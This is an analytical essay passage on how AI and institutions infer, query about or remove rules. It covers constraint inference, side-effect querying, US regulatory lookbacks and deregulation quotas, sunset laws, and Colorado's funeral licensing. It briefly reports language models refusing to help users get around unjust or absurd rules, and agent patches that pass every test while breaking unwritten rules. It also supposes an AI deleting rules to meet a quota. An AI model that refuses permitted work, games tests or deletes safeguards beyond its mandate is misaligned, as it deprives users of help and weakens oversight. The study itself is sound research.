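where s₀ is the present state and the sum covers every history τ that ends there. If a careless Alice would break the vase on half of her trips, it would survive ten trips with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. An intact vase is then strong evidence that she cares about it.

The researchers tested the algorithm in small grid worlds in which the robot's instructions left something out. The robot avoided the vase and did not step on a toy train. With no instructions, it harvested apples after seeing two in a basket. When told only to go to a door, it also gave the train a battery. A robot that was simply penalized for changing any feature broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place.

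The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Her behaviour then provided no evidence about the vase, and the robot walked over it. When the researchers withheld her starting point, so that she might have started anywhere, some of her possible routes passed the vase and the robot avoided it. In the battery test, the robot acted correctly, but partly because of a mistaken inference. Alice had used up a battery to keep the train running, and the algorithm inferred both that she wanted a running train and, wrongly, that she disliked batteries. The algorithm also cannot detect preferences that the world satisfies without human effort, such as the preference for oxygen in the atmosphere.

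In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues extended the approach beyond grid worlds. They used learned models to simulate human actions backwards in time and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

Applied to a rulebook, this approach would treat a rule's survival as evidence that people want it, much as Chesterton did with the fence. This depends on the assumption that people would have removed a rule they didn't want. Alice acts at every step, whereas a legislature may leave a licensing law alone for decades. Alice is also one person, while a law affects many people with different interests. Thornton and Timmons attribute the survival of most licences to lobbying by licence holders and to the cost of sunset reviews. An algorithm that inferred preferences from these laws might therefore learn what licence holders want rather than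 what the public wants.

### Inferring constraints from behaviour

A record of what people did contains more information than a snapshot. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses such records to infer what people were not allowed to do. The method takes a model of the environment, a known reward (such as reaching a goal by a short route), a set of demonstrations and a list of candidate constraints. Each candidate forbids one state, one action or one feature.

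The algorithm first predicts how people would behave without any extra constraints, giving each path a probability proportional to e^R, where R is the path's reward. It then adds the candidate constraint that rules out the most predicted paths without ruling out any observed ones. It repeats this until another constraint would hardly improve the fit.

The mathematics shows which constraints it can find. If a constraint forbids paths with a combined predicted probability of p, and none of N independent demonstrations takes them, adding the constraint makes the demonstrations more likely by a factor of

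1 / (1 − p)^N.

Suppose drivers at the depot would take a short cut past the tanks on 60% of trips if it were allowed, and none of 20 recorded trips uses it. That record is about 91 million times more likely if the short cut is banned than if it is allowed. If drivers would make some other move on only one trip in 1,000, its absence from all 20 trips is just 2% more likely with a ban than without one, so the algorithm will probably not infer the ban.

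This happened in the researchers' own test on a 9-by-9 grid. With 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered constraints of all three types but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that agents heading for the goal would rarely have made anyway. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm correctly inferred that something was in the middle, but it marked only some of the blocked squares and wrongly marked three free ones.

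The method therefore misses slack constraints, which also look worthless to a reviewer with data from ordinary months. It also requires demonstrations without violations, so if a single recorded driver takes the short cut, the algorithm cannot infer the ban. Nor does the method reveal why a constraint exists. Scobee and Sastry count both a speed limit and the limits of a car's engine as constraints, since both keep certain behaviour out of the record. For a written rule, the reviewer already has the wording, so the method would mainly show whether the rule changes what people do.

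Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) started from this formulation. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a related approach, which trains a classifier to distinguish the states that an expert visits from those that a reward-seeking learner visits. States that only the learner visits are presumably forbidden. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and tests an alternative on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumptions that all experts have the same goals and that their reward is known. It sorts demonstrations into groups, learns each group's preferences and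 infers the constraints that the groups share. Otherwise, a driver who prefers another road could look like one who is obeying a ban.

### Asking which things may change

An agent can also ask the user what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) proposes a way to choose the questions. The agent has a complete model of its environment and sorts the environment's features into those it may change (free), those it may not (locked) and those it is unsure about (unknown). It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. The user will answer one query about at most k features.

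In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the best plan on the assumption that every unknown feature is free, and note which of them the plan changes. Lock those features in various combinations and plan again, until no new features appear. A feature that no best plan would ever change is not worth a question.
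2. For each possible set of k remaining features, imagine the answers that would make the agent most regret not having asked about a different set.
3. Ask about the set for which this worst-case regret is smallest, and make a new plan with the answers.

The researchers ran 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The algorithm matched an exhaustive search and took much less time as k grew. Its advantage over a greedy shortcut was largest when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only some of them. If the robot could ask about nearly everything, the choice of questions hardly mattered.

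A deletion objective removes much of this advantage. When every deletion scores points, the best plan deletes every rule it is allowed to, so the agent has reason to ask about every rule and the first step eliminates nothing. If the score is the burden removed, the agent minimizes worst-case regret by asking about the k most burdensome rules. If each rule counts the same and there are many more rules than questions, one set of questions is as good as another. The agent would still be much safer than one that deleted rules before asking about them, because it would leave alone every rule it had not asked about.

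The answers can still mislead the agent. The basic method assumes that permission to change one feature does not depend on another. But the depot's owner might truthfully agree to remove the second worker's check because the alarm is there, and to remove the alarm because the worker is there. The agent would then delete both. Zhang and colleagues discuss conditional permissions as an extension, but the number of cases to consider can grow as large as the number of states in the model. The method also assumes that the user knows the answer, and the depot's owner may never have heard about the alarm test.

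Two later papers consider agents that know less. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers an agent that has no plan it knows to be safe. The agent tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent whose model omits the side effect. The agent may push a box across a rug with a model that does not include rugs getting dirty, so it cannot ask whether dirtying the rug is acceptable. The proposed remedies are to learn from user feedback and to change the environment so that less can go wrong.

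### Language models and recorded reasons

Much of the evidence about a rule's purpose is in text, which language models can read in bulk. They also seem to understand purposes when someone supplies them. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) ran five experiments with 13 models on rules whose wording and purpose can conflict. For example, a restaurant bans dogs because unruly pets disturb customers. The wording excludes a blind customer's well-trained guide dog, which wouldn't disturb anyone, and allows a noisy parrot, which would. The models gave weight to both wording and purpose, much as people did, even for cases that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended. But each case stated the rule's purpose, so the experiments tested whether models can apply a purpose, not whether they can find one. Models also don't always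 act on what they understand. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that they refuse to help users get around rules that are unjust or absurd.

Finding a purpose is harder, partly because people often do not write it down. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 code changes in five open-source projects, along with the related comments and discussions. It found a stated goal for 61 of the changes, but an explanation of why the change was needed for only 34, and a mention of side effects for two. In one case, the developers of a networking library had removed a feature with the message "Dropping ALPN support". The reason, a bug that could crash programs, was in older discussions.

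The researchers then built a tool that uses a language model to find and summarize such explanations. In a test on 50 changes, it found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, though only 51.4% of the sentences it picked were relevant. Twelve programmers found the summaries useful. These results are encouraging for changes whose reasons were written down. For the other 29 changes, the need may be recorded in chats or emails, which the researchers did not search, or may exist only in somebody's memory.

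Grading the answers is also a problem. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) had models write reasons for 15 changes to Romanian law and compared them with the official statements of reasons. This is a sensible test of drafting, but as a test of whether a model knows what a law is for, it would penalize a model that correctly recognized that the official reason was a pretext.

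Constraints can disappear even when nobody asks a model to remove any. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had an AI agent rewrite 12 features of a shopping-mall management system in a modern programming language. The new code's equivalence to the old in business rules and stored data averaged 92% for simple features but 47% for the two most complex ones. The agent had the complete old source code in each case, so being able to read the code was not enough to preserve what it did. Interactions between rules may be part of the difficulty, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, where deleting one rule also weakened other checks.

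Some developers are trying to record the reasons for constraints when they add them. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) addresses patches that pass every test but break a rule nobody has written into the code. When an expert rejects such a patch, the paper proposes storing a new test together with the policy it protects, so that a later maintainer can see why the test exists. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a project in which every agent mistake that might recur leads to a written rule or an automatic check, with its rationale in a log. This process only adds rules, so the log will matter more as the rulebook grows.

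Without such records, engineers can less safely assume that a sensible colleague had a reason for adding a puzzling piece of code. *Chesterton's Fence is no more* (2025) describes an engineer's former habit of leaving such code alone on that assumption, and argues that AI-generated code is undermining the habit. A log would help separate code that has a reason from code that never had one, but it would help less with uses that develop later. At the depot, a log would have preserved the marshal's concern about schoolchildren, but it would have included the alarm test only if someone had gone back to add it.

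## What rule reviews and expiry clauses removed

US presidents have ordered agencies to review their existing rules since Jimmy Carter did so in 1978, and most states began to put expiry dates on agencies at about the same time. Both practices have produced thousands of reviews but far fewer deletions. Deletions are hard to count because officials tend to report repeals, revisions, abandoned proposals and plans under a single heading such as "deregulatory actions".

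### Federal lookbacks

The most careful count covers the start of the review of existing rules that President Obama ordered in January 2011. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2014 that 22 agencies had planned 665 reviews and completed 246 of them by the end of August 2013. Of the completed reviews, 225 led to amendments of the Code of Federal Regulations, 18 led to some other step such as new guidance, and three led to no action.

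The 225 amendments include revised, clarified and deleted text. GAO did not count these separately, so the number of repeals is unknown. The agencies' stated aims suggest that repeal was not the usual result. They expected 112 of the reviews to make a rule more effective, 99 to reduce its burden, 93 to clarify it or make some other administrative change, and 44 to bring it into line with a new statute (some reviews had several aims). One change let customs officers publish notices of seized property on a government website instead of in a local newspaper.

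Other changes did remove a safeguard. The Department of Health and Human Services dropped a requirement that staff other than physicians have special training in giving blood transfusions and intravenous drugs, and expected this and related changes to save more than $5 billion over five years. That figure does not include any change in the risk to patients. Agencies quantified savings in only 38 of the 246 reviews, and GAO did not check whether the savings occurred. The Federal Communications Commission, an independent agency outside the group of 22, provided the clearest count of actual repeals, having eliminated about 190 obsolete regulations.

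The results of a review seem to depend a good deal on who chooses the rules. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) covered more than 1,300 reviews that nine agencies completed between 2001 and 2006. When a law had required the review, the most common result was no change. One office in the Department of Agriculture began 19 such reviews and changed nothing, because its regular contact with the industry had already alerted it to the problems. Reviews that agencies chose to do led to changes more often. The 2011 order let agencies pick their own candidates, which probably explains why so few of those reviews ended without action.

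Agencies may have changed some of these rules anyway. In a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, Aldy (2014) followed 37 actions that eight departments and agencies had listed as part of the lookback. By September 2014 the agencies had issued final rules on 25 of them, and only 14 of those rules mentioned the lookback. Aldy suggests that some of the others were already in progress. Over the two years Aldy examined, executive agencies issued 49 major rules, excluding those that mainly transfer money, and attributed five of them to the lookback.

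The programme picked up somewhat in later years. According to Brookings' *Assessing regulatory retrospective review under the Obama administration* (2017), the same 22 agencies listed 459 initiatives in July 2016 and had turned 238 of them into final rules by the following April. About 14% of these were major rules, compared with 2% of all rules. The White House counted some 800 completed reviews over the whole programme. Even if every review had produced a rule, they would have made up only 3.6% of the rules agencies issued in those years. Some of the rules added requirements. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, calculated in *Administration's Last "Regulatory Review" Adds $22 Billion in Costs* (2016) that the actions in the final set of reports had increased costs on balance and added 17.1 million hours of paperwork. The order allowed for such increases, since agencies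 were to expand rules where a review supported it.

Two of the better-known deletions relied on a substitute, as did Colorado's decision to stop licensing egg candlers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ended a requirement that petrol pumps capture vapour during refuelling, because newer cars had equipment that already did this. It expected the change to save $87 million a year, and the proposal drew just 30 public comments. The EPA also exempted milk containers and piping from its rules on spills, since the Department of Agriculture already regulated them. Both arguments may well be right, but the lookback had no good way to record which remaining rules now provided the protection that deleted ones had. Agencies reported their progress in tables that usually gave each rule its own row. Aldy searched all the progress reports for the word "cumulative" and found it once, in a reply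 to a comment. There it referred to burdens that add up across rules, but a row-by-row table would presumably miss overlapping protection too.

Agencies also knew little about what the rules had achieved. In *Moving Forward with Regulatory Lookback*, Coglianese (2013) wrote that too many of the reviews were "little more than glances in the rearview mirror" and drew on anecdotes and expert impressions. Among the 1,300 reviews before 2007, GAO found only two that focused on checking a rule's original estimates of costs and benefits. Coglianese proposed guidelines for measuring what a rule had caused, an evaluation plan for each significant new rule, and White House letters naming old rules that deserved close review. Aldy found no plan for a future review in any of the major rules from the two years in the sample.

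A good review can nevertheless find problems that a count of deleted rules would miss. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had a standard for factory presses that start automatically once a sensor shows that the danger zone is clear. The standard required an approved outside organization to validate each system, but none had sought approval since the standard took effect in 1988, so no company used the systems. A reviewer with a quota of rules to delete could have removed the whole standard as unused. The agency instead set out to replace the unworkable validation step with a technical standard that companies could meet. It expected the change to improve both safety and productivity.

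Earlier presidents announced larger cuts. Under Bill Clinton, agencies proposed to eliminate 16,000 pages of regulations and reduce burdens by about $28 billion a year. George W. Bush's administration asked the public to nominate rules for reform, received more than 370 suggestions and began to revise about 100 rules. Aldy concludes that every round removed some rules, but that nobody can say how many of them agencies would have removed anyway.

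### Two for one, then ten for one

In 2017 President Trump replaced open-ended review with a quota that required agencies to eliminate at least two rules for every significant new one. Aldy had criticized a similar idea in 2014, when Congress was considering bills that would make an agency offset the cost of each new rule by repealing old ones. If an existing rule and a proposed rule each do more good than harm, society is best off with both, but under the quota the agency can adopt the new one only by giving up the old one. Aldy also compared a rule that costs $100 million and yields $10 billion in benefits with one that costs $10 million and yields $1 million. A reviewer who ranks rules by cost will delete the first before the second.

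Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A provisional look at the Trump 2.0 deregulation record* reports that, by the administration's own count, agencies took 240 deregulatory actions and 97 regulatory ones between 2017 and 2020. That ratio of about 2.5 to one was enough to meet the quota. But the president's press secretary claimed a ratio of seven to one, and the campaign claimed 22 to one on its website, according to BloombergQuint's *Trump Is No 'Deregulator In Chief'*, by the legal scholar Natasha Sarin.

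Coglianese, Sarin and Shapiro (2020), in *Deregulatory Deceptions*, checked these claims against agencies' own records and found them overstated. Their essay in The Regulatory Review, *Deceptive Deregulation* (2020), explains that the lists grew so long by including withdrawals of rules that had only been proposed, repeals of guidance documents that were not regulations, and deregulatory actions that agencies had proposed but not completed. The White House also counted deregulatory actions of any size but only "significant" new rules. According to Reason's *Trump Brags About Deregulation*, the 176 deregulatory actions of fiscal year 2018 ranged from wider use of telemedicine for veterans to the repeal of an animal welfare regulation, and agencies had begun many of them under Obama.

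The ratio of deleted rules to new ones has another weakness, even if every entry is a genuine repeal. It rises when agencies delete more rules, but also when they add fewer. A two-for-one quota requires two deletions for each new rule, so an agency that adds no rules doesn't have to delete any. This seems to be roughly what happened. In the last nine months of 2017, the White House finished reviewing only 46 final rules, compared with 205 in the same months of 2009 and 207 in those of 2001. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that agencies repealed few old rules under the quota because they issued so few new ones. Its later *Deregulation under Trump* put the total number of final rules about 40% below that under Bush or Obama.

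A 2025 order raised the quota to ten for one. The White House reported 129 deregulatory actions for every new regulation in the first eight months, with savings of $211.8 billion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deregulation's year-end illusion* traces that ratio to 646 deregulatory actions and five significant new rules. With 50 new rules, the same 646 actions would have produced a ratio of 13 to one. *Behind the $211.8 Billion*, from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, found that the ratio again counted a range of deregulatory actions but only significant new rules. It concluded that most of the effect came from issuing fewer rules and that "true deregulation remains elusive". Three actions accounted for more than 80% of the savings, including one from the Treasury's financial crime bureau that accounted for $129 billion.

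Critics who dispute the counts may still grant that the policy had an effect. Dan Goldbeck of the American Action Forum told Government Executive (2026) that slowing the pace of new rules may be the more significant result, because it spares businesses surprises. But a slowdown in new rules provides much less evidence than the removal of old ones about what happens when an established safeguard disappears.

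The 702 rules and $1.5 trillion in savings in the July 2026 plan are targets. The 2011 lookback gives some idea of how many targets agencies reach. When each count ended, 37% of the reviews counted by GAO, 52% of the initiatives counted by Brookings and 68% of Aldy's small sample had led to a final result. At those rates, 702 targets would yield about 260 to 475 completed actions. This is a rough guess, since the current administration is keener on repeal than Obama's was, and some of its targets are more contentious.

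| Programme | Planned | Completed | What the completed figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 lookback, to August 2013 | 665 reviews | 246 | Amendments, other steps and decisions to do nothing |
| 2011 lookback, initiatives listed in July 2016 | 459 initiatives | 238 by April 2017 | Final rules, whether they cut or add requirements |
| Two-for-one order, 2017–2020 | Two deletions per significant new rule | 240 | Actions that the White House classed as deregulatory, without the smaller ones |
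| Ten-for-one order, 2025 | Ten deletions per significant new rule | 646 | Deregulatory actions of any size |
| Plan of July 2026 | 702 rules | None counted | The figure is a target |

The completed figures count finalized repeals, whether or not they lasted. An agency finishes a repeal when it publishes a final rule, and opponents can then sue. If a court strikes the repeal down, the constraint returns, but the repeal stays in the count. This record doesn't show how many repeals the courts have struck down, and that gap matters most for the largest ones. The EPA valued one of its repeals at more than $1.3 trillion and called it the biggest deregulatory action in US history. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises*, from March 2026, Stuart Shapiro expected very significant consequences from it, but only "if it holds up in court".

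### Sunset reviews in the states

Sunset laws should produce more deletions than lookbacks because agencies close by default. Between 1976 and 1989, states terminated about 13% of the agencies they reviewed. McNeely's 1994 article *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* cites this figure, the best-known national one, from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Texas terminated a couple of dozen agencies, mostly minor ones, many of them in the early years.

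*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected later results from 11 states. Of 505 reviews between 2005 and 2014, 104 (21%) ended in the elimination of a board or law. Ohio accounts for most of the eliminations because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states the share was about 11%, and four of them eliminated nothing.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977, 42 agencies and programmes abolished, and another 54 abolished with their functions transferred or consolidated.

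| Tally | Reviews | Eliminated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunset states, 1976–1989 (McNeely) | not given | not given | about 13% |
| Ohio, 2005–2010 (Baugus and Bose) | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Ten other states, 2006–2014 (Baugus and Bose) | 231 | 25 | 11% |
| Texas since 1977, abolished outright | 603 | 42 | 7% |
| Texas since 1977, including transfers and mergers | 603 | 96 | 16% |

The last two rows differ so much because a state can abolish an agency and keep its rules. In 2025 the Texas legislature let the state's lottery commission expire by declining to pass a bill to continue it, and moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department. After a 2002 review, Maryland closed its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and put a new committee under the nursing board in charge of the profession. Anyone who measured lost protection by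 counting closed agencies would include both cases, even though the states still regulated these activities.

An agency can also survive its review but lose many of its rules. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, Texas ended 68 types of licence, registration and permit in fields it considered low-risk, such as cemetery brokerage and guard dog training. More than 100,000 businesses and people had held them. After a review in 2018 and 2019, the state cut the types of alcohol licence and permit from 75 to 36, partly by merging the categories for beer and ale.

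These numbers are surprising compared with those of Thornton and Timmons, who found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Courts brought about two of them, and reviews preceded at least two more, for Colorado's egg candlers and funeral directors. In four of the eight, people soon tried to bring the licence back. The two counts use different units, since Texas includes permits and registrations for businesses as well as licences for occupations. The Texas cuts also came later, after a 2013 law required the commission to ask whether a licence served a meaningful public interest and whether market forces or private certification could serve the same purpose. A legislature can therefore raise the removal rate of sunset reviews by changing the questions that reviewers must answer.

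### Did sunset laws make states richer?

"An Iridescent Sunset", a 2025 study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, attributes very large economic gains to these laws, using data on US states from 1963 to 2022. According to *New Research* from the Cicero Institute, the policy group where Quandt is chief economist, the study separates laws that put agencies on a schedule, laws under which individual rules expire, and resets led by the executive. For the first group it uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares income changes in states that adopted a law with changes over the same years in states that had not, so that the effects of a national boom or recession cancel out. It also uses *synthetic controls*, in which a weighted average of other states estimates what one adopting state would have looked like without the law.

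In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adopting a sunset law was associated with a rise in real GDP per person of about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years. The Cicero Institute gives a range of 27% to 60% for laws that cover agencies. Quandt and Jones attribute the gain to the first reviews, which eliminate agencies of little value, and say the effect then fades.

The 27% figure is hard to believe as an effect of the laws. It would require an extra 2.4 percentage points of growth every year for a decade, more than doubling the usual American rate of about 2%. The removals look far too small to have done that, since states closed roughly one in eight of the agencies they reviewed, and most of those closed in Texas were minor. Baugus and Bose cite an estimate that sunset reviews saved Texas $783.7 million over 27 years at a cost of $28.6 million. That is an excellent return,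 but it comes to less than two dollars a year for each resident. They also cite a dissertation by Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than others, though the difference could be due to chance. Sunset laws might also help indirectly if the threat of expiry makes the surviving agencies behave better, or if the closed agencies had been holding back private business, but these effects would have to be enormous to account for the 27%.

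The comparison is also fragile. According to McNeely, three states passed sunset laws in 1976 and 22 more in 1977, so anything else that helped those states in the following years, such as high oil prices, could look like an effect of the laws. Baugus and Bose count only three states that have never had a sunset law of any kind (Iowa, Massachusetts and North Dakota), which leaves few for comparison. In Quandt's own checks, dropping states without a good match made the average gain much smaller, and the estimate for some groups of adopters was negative. The results are compatible with a modest benefit in some states, but they provide little support for a gain of 27%.

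Laws that make individual rules expire are closer to this subject than laws that make agencies expire, but only four states have adopted them. Tennessee's, from 1991, is the strictest. A new administrative rule there expires within a year unless the legislature renews it. Jones and Quandt estimate that income per person ended up about $3,000 above that of the synthetic Tennessee. Their estimates for New Hampshire and Utah are positive but inconclusive. One success in a few attempts is weak evidence, especially when nobody has shown how many rules Tennessee's legislators allowed to expire.

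Idaho would be the most informative case because its whole rulebook lapsed in 2019. The Cicero Institute classes this as an executive-led reset and considers it too recent to evaluate fully. The size of the lapsed code is a poor measure of how much was removed. If a governor can reissue the rules that agencies want to keep, only the rules that never return count as removed, and a reliable count of those would be more useful than an estimate of the state's growth.

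### Why so little was removed

Part of the explanation is that reviews take a lot of work. Baugus and Bose estimate that a single sunset review can take several hundred to several thousand hours. Seven of the nine agencies that GAO questioned for its 2014 report named competing priorities as a major obstacle, and several had told GAO in 2007 that they cut reviews first when money ran short. The federal mine safety agency, for example, was looking for a contractor to help decide which rules to review, but it stopped the search to write new rules that Congress demanded after a series of mining accidents in 2006.

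Much of the expense of a review comes from finding out what the rule prevents. Five of the nine agencies told GAO they lacked data on what their rules had improved. The Department of Transportation said that better figures would require police officers to fill in longer accident forms. Agencies often had no record of conditions before older rules took effect. Safety agencies with access to death certificates or hospital records found reviews much easier.

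When reviewers have no evidence about a rule, the default outcome of the review determines whether the rule stays. GAO described one agency that received no public comments on a rule, carried out no further analysis and concluded that the rule needed no change. Under the procedure the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission used in 2025, the same lack of comments would have set the rule on course to expire.

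Thornton and Timmons explain that lobbying against repeal works because each licence holder stands to lose a good deal, while the gain to the public is thinly spread. Licence holders therefore have much more reason to attend the hearing. The economist William White adds that repeal lowers wages faster than licensing raises them. A new licensing law usually exempts people already in the trade, so wages rise slowly as those people retire, but repeal lets newcomers in at once. Regulators can also have an interest in keeping a rule, since revising it may look like admitting they got it wrong.

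Sunset reviews can attract lobbyists because the bill that continues an agency must pass, so people try to attach other business to it. A review of the Texas utility commission, for instance, turned into a fight over telephone deregulation. During the 1993 review of the state's insurance regulator, Governor Ann Richards complained that lobbyists were using the process to undo her reforms and called it "the lobbyists' full-employment act". She and the leaders of both legislative chambers backed an attempt to end the sunset law.

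Even when reviewers recommended repeal, legislators often ignored them. Hawaii's auditor advised the state at least three times to deregulate barbers and beauty workers, and the legislature kept both licences each time. Colorado's reviewers recommended ending the regulation of manicurists in 1999 and of respiratory therapists in 2004, without success. Maryland's reviewers recommended the same for foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012. Thornton and Timmons describe nine state efforts up to 2014 to end many licences at once. Most covered a dozen or more occupations with low educational requirements, and none succeeded.

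But politics cannot be the whole explanation, because most reviews never recommended repeal. Thornton and Timmons found that sunset reviewers usually advised states to continue a licence, and officials at the agencies in GAO's 2007 study said that a review that led to no changes could confirm that a rule was working. Some of the surviving rules were presumably worth keeping, while others may have survived because reviewers had no data with which to argue against them. The removal rate alone does not show which reason applies, so it is poor evidence that a rulebook is either sound or bloated.

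The same obstacles also determined which constraints disappeared. A rule was most likely to be removed if it was obsolete, few people cared about it, or something else already served its purpose. An AI system that could delete rules directly and had a large quota to meet would go well beyond these easy cases. This suggests that the harms that followed past removals tend to understate the harm such a system could do.

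## What harm followed when constraints were removed

Agencies rarely go back to see what happened after they repealed a rule, so most of the evidence of harm comes from cases that a journalist, a court or an economist had reason to investigate. These cases are unlikely to be typical, because uneventful repeals attract no attention. Colorado's decision to stop licensing funeral directors is a partial exception. The state reconsidered it four times in forty years and published its reasoning, which shows what the reviewers knew and what they missed.

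### Colorado's funeral licences

Colorado created a board of embalming examiners in 1913, when people feared that badly embalmed bodies would spread smallpox. According to *Funeral Service Practitioners* (Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies, 2002), by 1977 the state auditor considered this purpose moot because smallpox was gone and antiseptic methods were standard. The auditor also found that the board had done little about prices and sales practices, and that its poor records made it hard to judge how it handled complaints. One of the state's first sunset reviews also recommended abolishing the board or, at most, keeping it as an advisory panel.

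The legislature first tried reform, with a 1978 law that gave the public three of the board's five seats and told the board to have every funeral establishment inspected at least once every three years. In 1983 it abolished the board and the licences. (Thornton and Timmons give the year as 1981, but the state's reviews give 1983.) The industry may have wanted this. A former secretary of the board told a newspaper in 2002 that the main cause was lobbying by funeral home owners, who did not want to pay for their staff to attend classes and take tests.

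Most of the rules of conduct stayed in force. A funeral home still had to embalm or refrigerate any body it kept for more than 24 hours, and it needed permission to embalm. But the board's inspections ended along with the licences, so nobody routinely visited funeral homes to check that they obeyed the remaining rules. The health department tried to inspect crematories every five years, for air pollution. The federal workplace safety agency did not inspect funeral homes routinely and usually answered a complaint by asking the employer to explain in writing. Colorado's bill had thus removed both the licence requirement and the regular check on how funeral homes did their work, but for most of the next forty years people argued about the licence requirement.

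Families paid less for funerals after the licences ended, which was a clear benefit. Few claims about the effects of removing a constraint are better supported. Pizzola and Tabarrok (2017), in *Occupational licensing causes a wage premium*, compared wages in Colorado's funeral industry with those in the same industry nationwide, before and after the repeal. Difference-in-differences, a stricter version of it and synthetic controls all suggested that licensing raises wages by 11% to 12%, and a separate comparison of individual workers in 1990 gave a similar figure. Licensing also raised prices and seemed to shift customers from cremation to burial, which costs more.

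The study did not measure how funeral homes treated the dead. The shift towards cremation may have made mistreatment easier to hide, though this is an inference the study did not test. Families can watch a burial, but they cannot tell whose ashes are in an urn, or whether they are ashes at all. Colorado cremated 40% of its dead in 1995 and about 46% in 2000, and the convenience and low cost of cremation would have made it more popular in any case. If cremation is harder for families to check, inspections were becoming more valuable as a protection in the years after the state gave them up.

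### Reviews that found little harm

Colorado law allows new regulation of an occupation only if the unregulated work clearly harms the public, the public needs an assurance of competence, and no cheaper measure would protect the public adequately. In 1990, funeral directors asked the state to restore licensing. The department reviewing the request found some malpractice since 1983 but "no widespread pattern of abuse", and rejected it.

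In 2002 eleven state representatives tried again, after investigators in Georgia found hundreds of bodies that a crematory had failed to cremate. They admitted that they could not document enough harm in Colorado and explained why: the public had no central place to complain, and no agency made regular unannounced inspections. The department looked for documented harm all the same and found four clear cases:

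- A funeral director sold funerals in advance without a licence to do so, and did not honour existing contracts at businesses he had bought.
- A man who transported bodies photographed at least 40 of them with party horns and banners.
- A crematory troubled its neighbours with smoke, smells and ash.
- An interim coroner embalmed without the family's permission after a fatal crash.

Courts or local government had dealt with all four, so the department concluded that existing safeguards were adequate. It also surveyed the state's 22 judicial districts, which reported 11 complaints in three years and no lawsuits. Health officials could not recall anyone reporting a breach of the 24-hour rule, but nobody was checking, and they would probably have said the same if funeral homes had regularly broken it. The department recommended no new regulation, although its review recorded a warning from several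 people in the trade that violations "could exist undetected for a long time" because the work happens out of public view and the state made no surprise inspections.

It relied partly on the industry's voluntary certification scheme as a substitute for licences. The department counted 201 certified practitioners out of an estimated 325 and took this as a sign of high standards. Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies' *Funeral Service Practitioners* (2007) counted 208, but this was only 18% of the workforce, which implies a total of about 1,150. The number of certified practitioners had hardly changed, so the earlier estimate of the workforce was probably much too low, and the scheme was already a weak safeguard in 2002. By 2023 the number had fallen to 43, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers to tackle licensure, oversight after bodies uncovered* (2023).

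The 2007 review accepted five cases of clear harm. In the worst, a funeral director faced more than 90 criminal counts, including theft from clients and failure to deliver cremated remains, and received six years in prison. The department reasoned that a licence would not have prevented any of the five cases, because all involved alleged breaches of existing law and none showed a lack of skill. This is a good argument against requiring more training, but it doesn't address breaches that a family cannot notice.

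The department acknowledged that complaints were hard to track without licensing. It asked the courts how many funeral cases they had handled and the health department how many crematories had violated their permits, but it got neither number. It recommended a compromise in which each establishment would register one director, whom the state could investigate and fine if somebody complained.

### Montrose, Penrose and Pueblo

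In 2018 the FBI raided a funeral home in Montrose that also traded in body parts, and courts later sent its two operators to prison. The legislature responded in 2022 by letting regulators inspect funeral homes without waiting for a complaint, but it did not require inspections.

In October 2023, people reported a terrible smell from the Return to Nature funeral home in Penrose. Investigators found about 190 bodies, some stacked on top of each other. Some had been there since 2019, according to court documents cited by Denver7. The owners had given families fake ashes.

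The official view changed within three months. A scheduled review of the mortuary code, published a week after the discovery, called for routine inspections. On 29 December 2023 the department published another review, this one of licensing, and concluded that the public "is harmed by the general lack of regulation" of the profession. It had rejected similar requests in 1990, 2002 and 2007, and in 2006 it persuaded the governor to veto a bill with tougher standards. The industry had submitted the new request before anyone found the bodies, but after the discovery at Penrose the department had far stronger evidence of harm than its earlier reviewers had.

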